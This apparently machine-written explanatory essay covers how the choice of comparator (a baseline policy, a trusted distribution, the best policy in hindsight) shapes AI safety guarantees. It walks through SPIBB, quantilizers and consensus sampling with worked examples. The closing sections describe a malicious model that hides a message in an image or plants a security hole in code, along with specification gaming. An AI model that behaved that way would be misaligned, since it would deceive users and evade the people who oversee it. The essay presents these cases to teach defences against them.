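# Choosing the Comparison Class Behind Safety Guarantees for Trained AI Systems

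## What it means to guarantee that a system is no worse than something else

A safety guarantee for a trained AI system is a claim, backed by proof or measurement, that there is a limit to how badly the system can behave. Most such guarantees are relative, meaning that the system will be no worse, or only slightly worse, than something else, such as the software it replaces or a trusted human doing the same job. They don't specify how much harm the other thing does.

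Other industries have rules of this kind. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites European transport regulation, where a principle called GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good") forbids new systems from being more dangerous than the state of the art.

No algorithm can guarantee few mistakes on every possible task, because some tasks are close to random and in others a limited sample is misleading. Machine learning researchers therefore use relative guarantees, which require an algorithm to perform nearly as well as a stated competitor could have. The need is clearest in online learning, where a program must choose repeatedly as results come in. Its losses can be arbitrarily high whatever it does, and *Near-Linear Time Algorithm with Near-Logarithmic Regret Per Switch for Mixable/Exp-Concave Losses* (2021) gives this as the reason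 the field measures a learner against a competitor.

### The parts of the statement

A policy is a rule, fixed or learned, that determines what a system does in each situation. A language model is a policy, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a map from a prompt to a probability distribution over complete responses. A pharmacist's working habits are also a policy, and so is "refuse every request".

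The value of a policy, written J, is the total reward it earns on average. Harm can enter J as negative reward, or one can track its probability separately. This choice matters because a guarantee about J covers harm only to the extent that the reward includes it. If the reward leaves out overdoses, for example, a theorem about J gives no guarantee about overdoses.

The comparator is the policy, person, model or state of the world against which the guarantee measures the system. Slack is the amount by which the system may fall short of the comparator. With a confidence level 1 − δ, where δ is a small number such as 0.05, the common form is:

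**With probability at least 1 − δ, J(new policy) ≥ J(comparator) − slack.**

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, start from the constraint that a new policy must be no worse than the baseline policy, the one already in use. Their learner has a fixed log of the baseline's past decisions and cannot try anything out before deployment. They had in mind software on many devices that nobody can patch quickly, and fields like crop management, where a decision's results may take years to appear and a bad update could stay in force all that time.

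In the constraint of Laroche and colleagues, the probability δ is taken over the environments that the logged data leave possible. In many other theorems, it is taken over the training data that the learner might have drawn. Neither is the chance that a given patient comes to harm, though δ is easy to misread that way. If the unlucky case of probability δ occurs, the guarantee places no limit on how bad the new policy can be.

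Some guarantees compare the system with a set of policies, called the comparator class, and require it to match or nearly match the best of them. The usual measure is regret, the comparator's total reward minus the system's. *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) first defines regret against one fixed choice, which an observer may pick in hindsight, and then against a class, as the largest regret against any member. Adding policies to the class can therefore raise the regret but not lower it.

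### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants an AI system to handle prescription requests. For every 10,000 requests, the current process makes 40 harmful errors. A careful pharmacist makes 10. The best policy that the model could have learned, given its architecture, would make 6. The system that the chain actually has makes 25, and a regulator has proposed a ceiling of 20. (The numbers are invented.)

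| Standard | Harmful errors per 10,000 requests | The new system, with 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Current process | 40 | 15 fewer errors |
| Careful pharmacist | 10 | 2.5 times as many errors |
| Best policy the model could have learned | 6 | regret of 19 |
| Fixed ceiling | 20 | fails by 5 |
| Refusing every request | 0 | 25 more errors, but it serves patients |

The system is the same in every row. It makes 15 fewer errors than the current process and 15 more than the pharmacist, so a vendor could use the figure 15 to argue for the system and a critic could use it to argue against it. The regret of 19 means that the model could have learned a better policy, but training didn't find it. The ceiling is the only standard that doesn't depend on how anyone or anything else performs.

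The last row shows why J must measure more than harm. If the reward counts only dispensing errors, refusing every request is the best policy, even though no patient gets any medicine. Suppose instead that each correctly filled prescription adds 1 to the score and each harmful error subtracts 300. Per 10,000 requests, the new system scores 9,975 − 7,500 = 2,475, refusal scores 0, and the current process scores 9,960 − 12,000 = −2,040. Under these weights, the chain would do better to refuse every request than to keep its current process.

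So far we have assumed that the error rates are known exactly. In practice someone has to estimate them, and a claim made with more confidence must allow more slack. Say the 40 and the 25 are counts from two separate trials of 10,000 requests. The difference of 15 has a standard error of about 8. At 95 per cent confidence, the chain can claim that the new system is better than the current process by at least about two errors. At 99 per cent, it can claim only, from the same data, that the new system is at most about four errors worse.

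### Slack as a difference and slack as a factor

The form above has additive slack, meaning the system may be worse by up to a fixed amount. A multiplicative guarantee instead limits the system's harm to a fixed multiple of the comparator's. Against the pharmacist, an additive slack of 5 errors and a factor of 1.5 both set a limit of 15 errors, which the new system fails to meet. With other comparators, the limits differ. If the comparator makes 1,000 errors, the additive rule allows 1,005 and the multiplicative rule allows 1,500. If it makes none, the additive rule still allows 5, while the multiplicative rule allows none.

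For rare disasters, whether a guarantee allows additive or multiplicative slack decides whether it is worth having. If the comparator causes a catastrophe once in a million uses, an additive slack of one in a thousand lets the new system cause about a thousand times as many, while a factor of 2 would limit it to two in a million. Learning theorems mostly give additive slack, and shrinking it takes many more samples. In the analysis of Huang and colleagues, the number of sampled responses that suffices for a slack of ε grows roughly as 1/ε³, so a slack ten times smaller takes about a thousand times as many samples.

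Factors have their own weakness because they need a true zero. Adding a bonus of 100 points per request to every policy's reward leaves all differences in J unchanged, but it moves the ratios towards 1 and makes them meaningless. Counts and probabilities of harm have a true zero, so factors are a more natural fit for harm tracked as a probability, and differences for J.

Some guarantees include both a multiplier and an added term. *Offline Imitation Learning from Multiple Baselines with Applications to Compiler Optimization* (2024) bounds the learned policy's loss by three times the comparator's loss, plus a term inversely proportional to the number of training examples. More data shrinks the added term but leaves the factor of three. In the pharmacy example, with unlimited data, this bound would allow 30 errors if the comparator were the careful pharmacist, so the new system would pass,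 but only 18 if it were the best learnable policy, so the system would fail.

### Bad comparators and unreachable ones

A system can satisfy a relative guarantee and still be harmful if its comparator is harmful. With the values used above, a replacement that makes 35 errors is better than the current process but still does more harm than good. If the current process made 400 errors, a system that made 390 would also satisfy the guarantee. The theorem would be correct in both cases, but it would not show that the system is safe, only that it is no worse than a process that should not have been in use.

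A guarantee that a new policy is no worse than the old one doesn't require any improvement, because keeping the old policy always meets it. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) uses this fact in a proof. Its method looks for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline. That advantage can't be negative, because keeping the baseline is one of the options and has an advantage of exactly zero. In one of the paper's examples, keeping the baseline, worth 1, solves this optimization problem even though a policy worth 1 + 2ε exists.

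The obvious remedy is to pick a better comparator, which is sometimes possible with more training. Huang and colleagues prove, for policies built on frozen pretrained features, that training can bring a model within ε of any chosen comparator with probability at least 1 − δ. The comparator need not be optimal, or even a policy the model could represent. The number of training steps and samples in their bound grows with a coverage coefficient. This coefficient is the ratio of the comparator's probability of giving a response to that of the base model (the model before this round of training), averaged over the comparator's own responses. For a comparator that draws N responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward, the coefficient is at most N, so matching the best of 16 draws takes fairly few steps and samples. A comparator that relies on responses the base model almost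 never gives can require impractically many.

Some guarantees cannot be achieved at all. In offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has only logged data, *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) calls competing with an arbitrary comparator the stronger and more desirable guarantee, then constructs a seemingly simple case in which it is impossible. It is impossible there even though the learner may assume that its candidate functions include the true value of each action under the best policy. The compiler work has a similar example in which the logs cover every action but fit two different reward functions equally well, so no method can reliably do better than the best existing baseline.

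Choosing a comparator partly means choosing how hard the guarantee will be to prove. A guarantee against a weak comparator is easy to prove but establishes little, while one against a strong comparator can require more information than the data contain.

### Why relative claims are popular

The usual defence of comparative guarantees is that a difference is often easier to measure than a total. Measurement errors that both sides share distort a comparison less than they distort a total. Comparing does not reduce sampling noise, since a difference between two separate estimates carries the noise of both. Suppose the pharmacy's auditors catch only half of all harmful errors, whoever makes them. They will record 20 for the current process, 5 for the pharmacist and 12 or 13 for the new system. The new system still does better than the current process and still makes about 2.5 times the pharmacist's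 errors, but it now seems to pass the ceiling of 20, which its true count of 25 exceeds. The comparison holds only if the auditors miss the same share of errors on both sides, and it too will be wrong if they overlook machine errors more often than human ones.

Williams and colleagues note that catastrophic outcomes are rare and depend on context, and that little empirical evidence supports any absolute estimate of their risk. They add that a comparison can still be informative when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, argue for using comparisons with more ordinary systems too, because the correct answers needed to score a system may be unavailable. An answer may be unknowable, as when a judge detains a defendant who might or might not have offended if released. It may also arrive years late or take too much expert time to obtain, or an organisation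 may prefer not to collect it. In their test case, two people in an office score each application, and managers want a language model to replace one of them. Nobody knows whether the old scores were right, but the new arrangement can still be compared with the old one.

Language models can often be evaluated only by comparison. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, observe that for open-ended tasks such as dialogue or creative writing, nobody observes a true numerical reward, but a human or machine judge can say which of two responses is better. They therefore work with the win-rate, the share of comparisons that a policy wins against a chosen opponent, with ties counting half. They prove that a scoring model's accuracy at picking the better of two responses does not by itself bound the shortfall in expected reward. The win-rate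 also doesn't measure how much worse the losing responses are, so an assistant that wins 9,975 of 10,000 comparisons may have 25 losses that are trivial or fatal.

### Five comparators, and the case for none

The literature uses five main kinds of comparator. The first is the policy already in use, which a new policy must improve on or at least match. The second is a trusted distribution of behaviour, where the guarantee limits how many times more likely the system is to produce an output than the trusted source is. The third, from online learning, is the best policy in hindsight, which makes the guarantee a bound on regret. The fourth is a mentor, a trusted human or policy that the learner can ask what to do. Some researchers prefer this comparator, especially where a first mistake could cause irreversible harm. The fifth, which companies and regulators often choose, is the world without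 the system, and they call the risk that the system adds marginal risk. Others reject all five and argue that only a limit on absolute risk is adequate, however badly the alternatives perform.

Two disputes affect these choices. The first is whether anyone can measure the comparator. Chen and colleagues assume that the existing process carries tolerable risk, but grant that organisations rarely quantify it. Even the existing policy may be unknown in detail. Laroche and colleagues assume that the learner has access to it, whereas *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) deals with learners that must estimate it from data. The second dispute is whether comparing each model with earlier ones keeps risk down. Small permitted increases can add up across releases, and wider use can raise total harm even when the rate of harm per use stays the same.

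## The policy already in use as the comparator

A new policy usually replaces an older one, so the older policy is the obvious comparator. The hospital, bank or website has used this baseline policy for some time and already accepts the amount of harm it causes, so nobody there has to decide how much harm is acceptable in general. The new policy will also learn from records the baseline produced, so the baseline's value can be estimated by averaging the rewards in those records.

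Defenders of this comparator can admit that the baseline has faults, because when a manager or regulator turns a new system down, the old one normally keeps running. In the pharmacy example, a ceiling of 20 errors would rule out the new system, which makes 25, and leave patients with the current process, which makes 40. A rule of "never worse than what we run now" would allow the new system.

In *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) argue that in healthcare it is ethical to deploy a new treatment policy only when we are confident that it is no worse than the existing ones. They also see a practical benefit, since an organisation with this confidence can run the new policy and tune it on live results.

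### Learning from a log

Most work on this comparator concerns offline learning, which uses a fixed log of the baseline's decisions. Each entry records a situation (a state), the action the baseline took, the reward, and the state that followed. The simplest learner averages these entries into a model of the environment and then adopts whatever policy gets the most reward in that model.

In an invented example of how this goes wrong, a system faces a single kind of decision with three possible actions, and the log holds 100 decisions.

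| Action | Baseline's probability | Times in the log | Mean reward in the log | True mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.80 | 80 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.15 | 15 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| c | 0.05 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The log is accurate about a and b, but it overstates the value of c because the five uses of c happened to go well. The simple learner therefore always chooses c and earns 0.2. The baseline earns 0.80 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.595, almost three times as much.

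If each reward is either 0 or 1, an action with a mean reward of 0.2 has only a 1 in 3,125 chance of succeeding five times in a row. But a realistic task has thousands of combinations of state and action, and a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick ones whose estimates are high by luck. Laroche and colleagues saw this in a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves. Even in large logs, some combinations of square and move appeared only once or twice, and the simple learner fairly often produced a catastrophic policy.

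### Testing a candidate on held-out data

One remedy is to test whatever policy the learner produces before releasing it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) sets aside four fifths of the log for this test and uses the remaining fifth to choose one candidate policy. The test computes a lower bound on the candidate's value, and the candidate passes only if the bound reaches a level that the user has set, typically an estimate of the baseline's value. Otherwise the program returns "no solution found" and the baseline stays in use.

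The split matters because each test can pass a bad policy with probability up to δ. If a learner tested two policies on the same data and kept whichever passed, the probability of error could be as high as 2δ, and a search over thousands would give no useful guarantee. Testing a single candidate on fresh data keeps the probability at or below δ.

The candidate has never run, so the test must estimate its value from decisions the baseline made. It uses importance sampling, which multiplies each recorded reward by the ratio of the candidate's probability of taking that action to the baseline's. Suppose the candidate in the example always takes c, and four of the five uses of c are among the 80 held-out decisions. Each of those four gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, and the other 76 decisions get a weight of 0. The estimate is still 1.0, but it is based on so few observations that the 95 per cent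 lower bound from a t-test is about 0.18. The candidate fails, as it should, but a candidate that always takes b, the best policy available, would fail too, because with about 12 held-out uses of b its lower bound stays below 0.4.

For a task with many steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step. If the candidate is 1.2 times as likely as the baseline to take each recorded action, the weight is about 6 after 10 steps and over 80 million after 100. A few records then dominate the estimate, and the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

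The method did well on short tasks. Thomas and colleagues tested it on a small grid, the standard "mountain car" control problem and advertising data from a Fortune 20 company, allowing a 5 per cent error rate in each case. On mountain car, using their strictest bound, which makes no assumption about the shape of the data, the method found improvements from 900 recorded runs, or 400 with cross-validation. With a bootstrap bound, which can exceed the permitted error rate, it needed as few as 50. The method wrongly passed a policy in under 0.6 per cent of cases on mountain car and never on the other two tasks.

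### Subtracting before taking the worst case

A pass-or-fail test accepts or rejects a whole policy, although the data may support changes in only some states. The method in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* instead looks for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline across all environments consistent with the log.

The paper's method subtracts the baseline's value from the new policy's before taking the worst case. The usual test instead compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case, though the two cases may assume different environments. In one of the paper's examples, the new policy makes a better choice in a well-understood state, worth 1 point, and then both policies pass through a poorly understood state worth either −10 or +10. The new policy's worst total is −9 and the baseline's best is +10, so the usual test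 rejects the new policy. But both policies get the same outcome in the poorly understood state, so the totals are either −9 against −10 or 11 against 10, and the new policy is ahead by 1 in both cases.

The best solution may have to be random. In another example, there are two plausible environments and two possible changes. Each change gains 1 point in a different environment and nothing in the other. Neither change guarantees a gain, but choosing between them by a coin toss guarantees an expected gain of half a point.

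The full problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. The paper also gives an approximation, which treats the effects of the baseline's own actions as perfectly known. In a simulation of customers using a website, averaged over 40 runs, the approximation improved on the baseline even with few samples, while a learner that trusted its model could do much worse than the baseline. Laroche and colleagues object that the approximation fails when the baseline takes every action some of the time, because it then treats all effects as known and behaves like the learner that trusts its model.

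### Copying the baseline where data are thin

The method of Laroche and colleagues is cheaper to compute. They call it safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB. It has four steps:

1. Count how often each combination of state and action appears in the log.
2. Mark every combination whose count falls below a threshold N.
3. For marked combinations, give the action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.
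4. In each state, move all the remaining probability to whichever unmarked action has the highest estimated value, and repeat until the policy stops changing.

With a threshold of 10, SPIBB marks only c in the three-action example. It keeps c at 0.05 and moves the other 0.95 to b, so it earns 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.675, compared with 0.595 for the baseline and 0.2 for the simple learner. With a threshold of 4, SPIBB marks no actions and always chooses c. With a threshold of 20, it marks both b and c and reproduces the baseline.

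The accompanying theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is no lower than the baseline's by more than

**slack = 4V/(1 − γ) × √( (2/N) × ln(2SA·2^S/δ) ) − estimated gain.**

V is the largest total reward possible, S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The estimated gain is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the model built from the log. A higher threshold shrinks the first term, but it also tends to shrink the gain because the policy can change in fewer places.

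In the example, with δ = 0.05 and no later steps, the slack is about 4.1. Rewards there never exceed 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out any outcome. SPIBB improved on the baseline because the estimate of b from the log happened to be right.

Laroche and colleagues rely heavily on experiments. On the 25-square grid, a move goes in the intended direction 75 per cent of the time. The baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 logs, trained a policy on each, and measured the average result and the average of the worst 1 per cent. A rival method that penalises rarely tried actions matched SPIBB on average, but its worst results on small logs fell below the baseline. SPIBB's worst results stayed at or above the baseline, except for small shortfalls with low thresholds and logs of ten runs.

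The SPIBB experiments also included randomly generated tasks with 50 states and baselines of varying quality. When the baseline was poor, almost every method improved on it, and SPIBB was too cautious on small logs. When the baseline was close to optimal, only SPIBB and its variant kept their worst runs acceptable. In a simulated helicopter task, a standard deep-learning method trained on the log did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst tenth of runs got the lowest possible score. A neural-network version of SPIBB beat the baseline on average at every threshold of 1 or more, and in its worst tenth of runs at thresholds of 8 or more.

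### A softer rule, and a gap in its proof

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt. If it is set at ten observations, an action with nine keeps its old probability, while an action with ten can become the only one chosen. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with a limit, ε, on the total size of the changes to action probabilities in each state, with each change multiplied by the uncertainty about that action.

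In the three-action example, with δ = 0.05, their formula for the uncertainty gives about 0.35 for a, 0.80 for b and 1.38 for c. A budget of 0.1 then lets the learner move 0.058 of probability from a to c, which it does because c's apparent advantage is large enough to outweigh its higher uncertainty. The policy's true value falls from 0.595 to 0.572. This loss is within the slack of 0.1 in the theorem for this case, but SPIBB would have avoided it.

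The soft method was meant to carry a more general guarantee, but *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that the proof does not hold up. The proof assumes that uncertainty about the next step never exceeds uncertainty about the present step by more than a certain factor, which must be below 1/γ. The counterexample is a state that is equally likely to lead to any of n end states, so each end state has only about 1/n as many observations as the first state. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, the end states are on average at least √n times as uncertain. For any γ above about 0.71, two end states are enough to break the assumption. On randomly generated tasks, Scholl and colleagues found no case with γ above 0.6 in which the assumption held, and experiments in this field commonly set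 γ at 0.95.

They repair the guarantee by requiring that, in every state, the new policy also do at least as well as the baseline when scored by the returns in the log. The repaired version is provably safe, but in their tests, with 10,000 runs per method, the best performer in the SPIBB family was another variant that has no safety proof. They also set δ to 1 to get the best performance from the soft methods, which makes the guarantee empty because it then holds with probability at least zero.

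### When nobody has written the baseline down

All these methods need the baseline's action probabilities, which a doctor or a call-centre worker cannot supply. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* estimates them by counting actions in the log. If a doctor chose a drug in 15 of 100 similar cases, the estimated probability is 0.15, which SPIBB then copies.

The price is extra slack, which the paper bounds by

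**2R/(1 − γ) × √( (3SA + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2n) ),**

where R is the largest single reward, n is the number of recorded runs from start to finish, and δ′ is a further allowance for error. The overall chance that the guarantee fails rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. For a task the size of the 25-square grid, with γ = 0.95 and δ′ = 0.05, getting this extra slack down to 0.1 takes about 25 million recorded runs. In experiments on random tasks and a continuous one, the estimated baseline cost little performance compared with the true one.

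### Relative pessimism

Counting stops working when states are images or sensor readings that never repeat exactly. Cheng and colleagues use neural networks instead, and their method subtracts the baseline's value before taking the worst case, as the regret method does. One network, the actor, produces a policy. A second, the critic, estimates the policy's rewards in the way that makes the policy look worst compared with the baseline while still fitting the log reasonably well. A setting β controls how closely the estimate must fit the log. The actor then selects the policy that scores best under these worst-case estimates.

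The proof that the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline is short:

- The true value function is among the critic's options and fits the log perfectly. The critic picks the harshest option, so its score for a policy never exceeds the policy's true advantage over the baseline (up to a positive constant).
- As in the regret method, keeping the baseline is allowed and scores exactly zero. Whatever the actor chooses must score at least that, and the true advantage is at least as large as the score.

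This argument does not depend on β. Cheng and colleagues contrast relative pessimism with absolute pessimism, which maximises a cautious estimate of the policy's own value. Absolute pessimism beats the baseline only at well-chosen settings, which are hard to choose offline. In one of their control tasks, relative pessimism outperformed the baseline for every β they tried from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism did so only in a narrow range. The proof assumes unlimited data, a critic flexible enough to represent the true values, and an actor able to represent the baseline. With finite data, the guarantee allows some shortfall from the baseline.

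Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related bound whose slack grows as the new policy favours actions the baseline seldom took. Developers use the same ratio between the two policies' action probabilities in penalties meant to keep a language model close to a reference model.

### Faults that the baseline passes on

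SPIBB's policy in the three-action example still takes c in 5 per cent of decisions. Always choosing b would give an average reward of 0.7, so taking c lowers the average by 0.025. If c were a dangerous drug combination, a million decisions would include 50,000 uses of it, the same number as under the baseline. SPIBB keeps c because c is rare. The worst mistakes in a well-run process are usually rare too, so SPIBB is most likely to copy the faults that matter most.

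Laroche and colleagues have a variant that may lower the probability of a rarely tried action but not raise it. It did better than the original in most of their tests, although it loses the guarantee. The variant would drop c if the five recorded uses had gone badly, but they went well, so it keeps c at 0.05, as the original does. A second log of 100 decisions would bring the count for c to about 10, enough to release it from the threshold, and its average would probably have fallen by then. But collecting those data requires someone to keep taking c.

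A more direct answer is to remove dangerous actions from the baseline itself. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that under SPIBB a policy counts as safe when it roughly matches a baseline that is only assumed to be safe. In their method, the user lists the unsafe states and the success states, and the log is used to compute a range for the probability of each transition. An action is allowed only if, even under the least favourable probabilities in these ranges, the system could still have a probability above 1 − θ of reaching success without passing through an unsafe state. This filter, called a shield, removes the forbidden actions from the baseline and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones. SPIBB then improves the resulting policy.

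Galesloot and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of four benchmarks. In the largest, a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run, regardless of the log's size. On the other benchmarks, the shield helped mainly when data were scarce. On random tasks, where many actions risk ending in a trap, shielded policies still started out with slightly negative scores, which in these tests means they sometimes reached an unsafe state.

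The shield can also block good actions. Suppose each action in the three-action example either succeeds or ends in an unsafe state, and all 100 recorded decisions succeeded. With θ = 0.2 and the method's usual 90 per cent confidence, 80 successful uses are enough for the shield to allow a, but 15 are too few for it to allow b. The shielded policy always takes a and earns 0.6, slightly more than the baseline and less than plain SPIBB. The method also requires knowing which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. Because θ is a fixed limit on risk, the safety of a shielded policy no longer depends only on comparison with the baseline.

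### Unrecorded harm, changing conditions and individual people

Like any guarantee about J, these don't cover harm that the reward omits. If b had a side effect that nobody recorded, SPIBB would still raise b's use from 15 to 95 per cent of decisions.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives defenders a partial reply. It shows that the guarantee for relative pessimism holds for every bounded reward function that agrees with the recorded one on the actions in the data, whatever rewards it assigns to actions the baseline never took. The guarantee therefore already covers an unforeseen disaster from a novel action, but it doesn't cover harm from a familiar action whose reward was recorded wrongly. Only better records can fix that problem.

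The methods also assume that the environment will stay as it was when the baseline produced the log. Thomas and colleagues say that their guarantees are only approximate if it changes. A change can hurt the improved policy more than the baseline, because an improved policy usually concentrates on fewer actions. If the mean reward of b falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the baseline's value drops to 0.565 and SPIBB's to 0.485, so the replacement is now worse than the baseline. Advertising firms commonly retrain every day because of such changes. Each retraining is another chance to accept a bad policy, and over k rounds the bound on the probability of doing so rises to kδ, as Thomas (2017) notes in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*.

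J is an average, so it can rise even if some people become worse off. Suppose that b is worth 1.0 to half the people and 0.4 to the other half, while a and c are worth the same to everyone. Replacing the baseline with SPIBB's policy raises the first group's average from 0.64 to 0.96 and lowers the second group's from 0.55 to 0.39. The overall average still rises from 0.595 to 0.675, and the guarantee applies only to that average.

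Making group membership part of the state protects the second group, because versions of these theorems hold separately in each state. But it also splits the data. Each group now has only seven or eight recorded uses of b, which is below the threshold of 10, so SPIBB keeps the baseline policy for everyone, and the first group loses a real improvement. A designer who wants the guarantee to cover smaller groups has to collect more data or accept fewer changes to the baseline.

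### How much data the guarantees need

The most serious objection is that useful guarantees require far more data than anyone has. On the 25-square grid, Laroche and colleagues used thresholds of around 5 to 20 observations for each combination of square and move. With a threshold of 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term of their slack is about 128, although no policy can earn more than 1 on this task. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million. Scholl and colleagues checked the provably safe methods and concluded that the bounds become useful only with "huge amounts of data". Galesloot and colleagues call the number of observations needed for a tight guarantee prohibitively large.

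One reply is that these figures describe the worst possible environment, and real ones are easier. With thresholds of 10 or 20, SPIBB's worst runs stayed close to the baseline or above it. Prior knowledge can also shrink the problem. In an energy-trading task from the paper on robust baseline regret, the physics of the battery was known and only price movements were uncertain, so the learner had to estimate transitions among 10 price levels instead of the effects of 1,000 combinations of state and action. The held-out test of Thomas and colleagues gave usable guarantees from hundreds of recorded runs, because its bound does not depend on the number of states. That test is the better choice for short tasks with a well-documented baseline.

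For longer tasks, the evidence that SPIBB is safe comes mostly from benchmarks, where researchers could run each new policy thousands of times in a simulator and check whether it beat the baseline. A hospital with one log and no simulator cannot do this. If it adopts SPIBB with a threshold of 20, it is relying on its task being like the ones in the experiments, because the theorem excludes no outcome at that threshold.

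## A trusted distribution of behaviour as the comparator

Guarantees relative to a baseline policy compare average rewards, so they miss any harm that the reward omits. A different approach compares behaviour directly. It treats the behaviour of a source that people trust, such as a careful professional or an older model, as a probability distribution over outputs. In this view, a new system is safe if it does little that the trusted source would not do.

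With a trusted distribution as the comparator, nobody has to list the harms in advance. This matters because some harms aren't visible even in the finished output. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives the example of an ordinary-looking picture that secretly encodes a credit card number. Inspecting the picture provably cannot reveal the message, but the model that generated it gives that exact picture a far higher probability than other models do.

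The basic tool is the density ratio, which is how many times likelier the system is to produce an output than the trusted source is. Write q for the system's probabilities and p for the source's, and suppose the ratio never exceeds R for any output y. For any set U of harmful outputs, adding up the probabilities gives

**q(U) = Σ q(y) ≤ R × Σ p(y) = R × p(U), with both sums over the outputs in U.**

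If the source does harm once in 10,000 outputs and R is 100, the system does harm at most once in 100 outputs. The proof uses no facts about U, so the bound covers hidden messages, insecure code and harms nobody has thought of yet. It also covers harm that varies in severity, since the system's expected damage is at most R times the source's.

The bound is useful only if the trusted distribution produces harm at a rate much lower than 1/R. The careful pharmacist in the earlier example makes 10 errors per 10,000 requests, so a cap of 100 would allow errors in one in ten requests. If the same pharmacist would deliberately poison someone once in a billion requests, the cap would allow one poisoning in 10 million. Kalai and colleagues therefore think their method is suited to guarding against misaligned goals, which a safe model should be extremely unlikely to pursue.

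### Picking at random from the best

The simplest system with a capped ratio is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a machine that maximises a score. A quantilizer ranks the trusted source's possible outputs by estimated reward, keeps the top fraction, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its trusted probability. If it keeps the top 1 per cent, each output it keeps becomes 100 times more likely and the others never appear, so R is 100. A maximiser would choose the highest-scoring output, even one that the source produces once in a trillion tries.

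No other rule with the same cap earns a higher expected reward than a quantilizer. The cap limits each output's probability to R times its trusted probability. Expected reward is highest when the top-scoring outputs get their full limit until the probabilities add up to 1, which is how a quantilizer assigns them. Keeping the best of N draws from the trusted distribution also caps each output's probability, at N times its trusted probability, because an output can be kept only if it is drawn.

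In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) looks for cases where the guarantee fails. He splits true performance into the stated reward and a part the designer left unstated. If the unstated part is never positive and lowers human performance by k on average, it lowers a quantilizer's by at most R × k. This bound can fail if the unstated part is sometimes positive. For example, if half of what humans do brings 1,000 points of unstated benefit and the other half brings 1,000 points of unstated harm, the average is zero, but a quantilizer might keep only the harmful half. If the unstated part can be arbitrarily good for some actions and arbitrarily bad for others, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

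Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. They beat reinforcement learners trained on the flawed reward in all three. A quantilizer that kept the top 1 per cent also clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations on a hopping robot task. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task that met the theorem's conditions. The pinball data held 380 demonstrations, so a strict quantilizer had only a few games to learn from.

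### Several models, some of them safe

A quantilizer needs a source that deserves trust. The consensus sampling of Kalai and colleagues needs only that s out of k models be safe, and the user doesn't have to know which ones. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
3. Accept the output with probability equal to the mean of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the mean of all k.
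4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain, meaning give no answer.

Take three models, with s = 2. If they assign probabilities of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 to an output, the algorithm accepts it with probability 0.03/0.04, or 75 per cent. Suppose instead that a malicious model assigns a probability of 0.3 to a program with a planted security hole, and the other two assign it a probability of one in a billion. The algorithm accepts that program about once in every 100 million times it comes up.

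The bound follows from a cancellation. The chance of drawing an output in a given round is the mean of all k probabilities, and multiplying by the acceptance probability leaves the mean of the s smallest. This can't exceed the mean over any s models, including the safest s. Over R rounds the chance grows by a factor of at most R, so

**probability of a harmful output ≤ R × average risk of the safest s models.**

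The abstention rate is exactly (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance that a single round produces an answer. Z depends on overlap, the amount of probability that the models place on the same outputs. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, Z is at least 0.1 whatever the third model does. Ten rounds then end without an answer at most 35 per cent of the time, and 29 rounds less than 5 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the ratio never exceeds 1/Z, which here is at most 10, so the extra rounds reduce safety less than the bound suggests. No other method can improve on both the abstention rate and the worst-case ratio.

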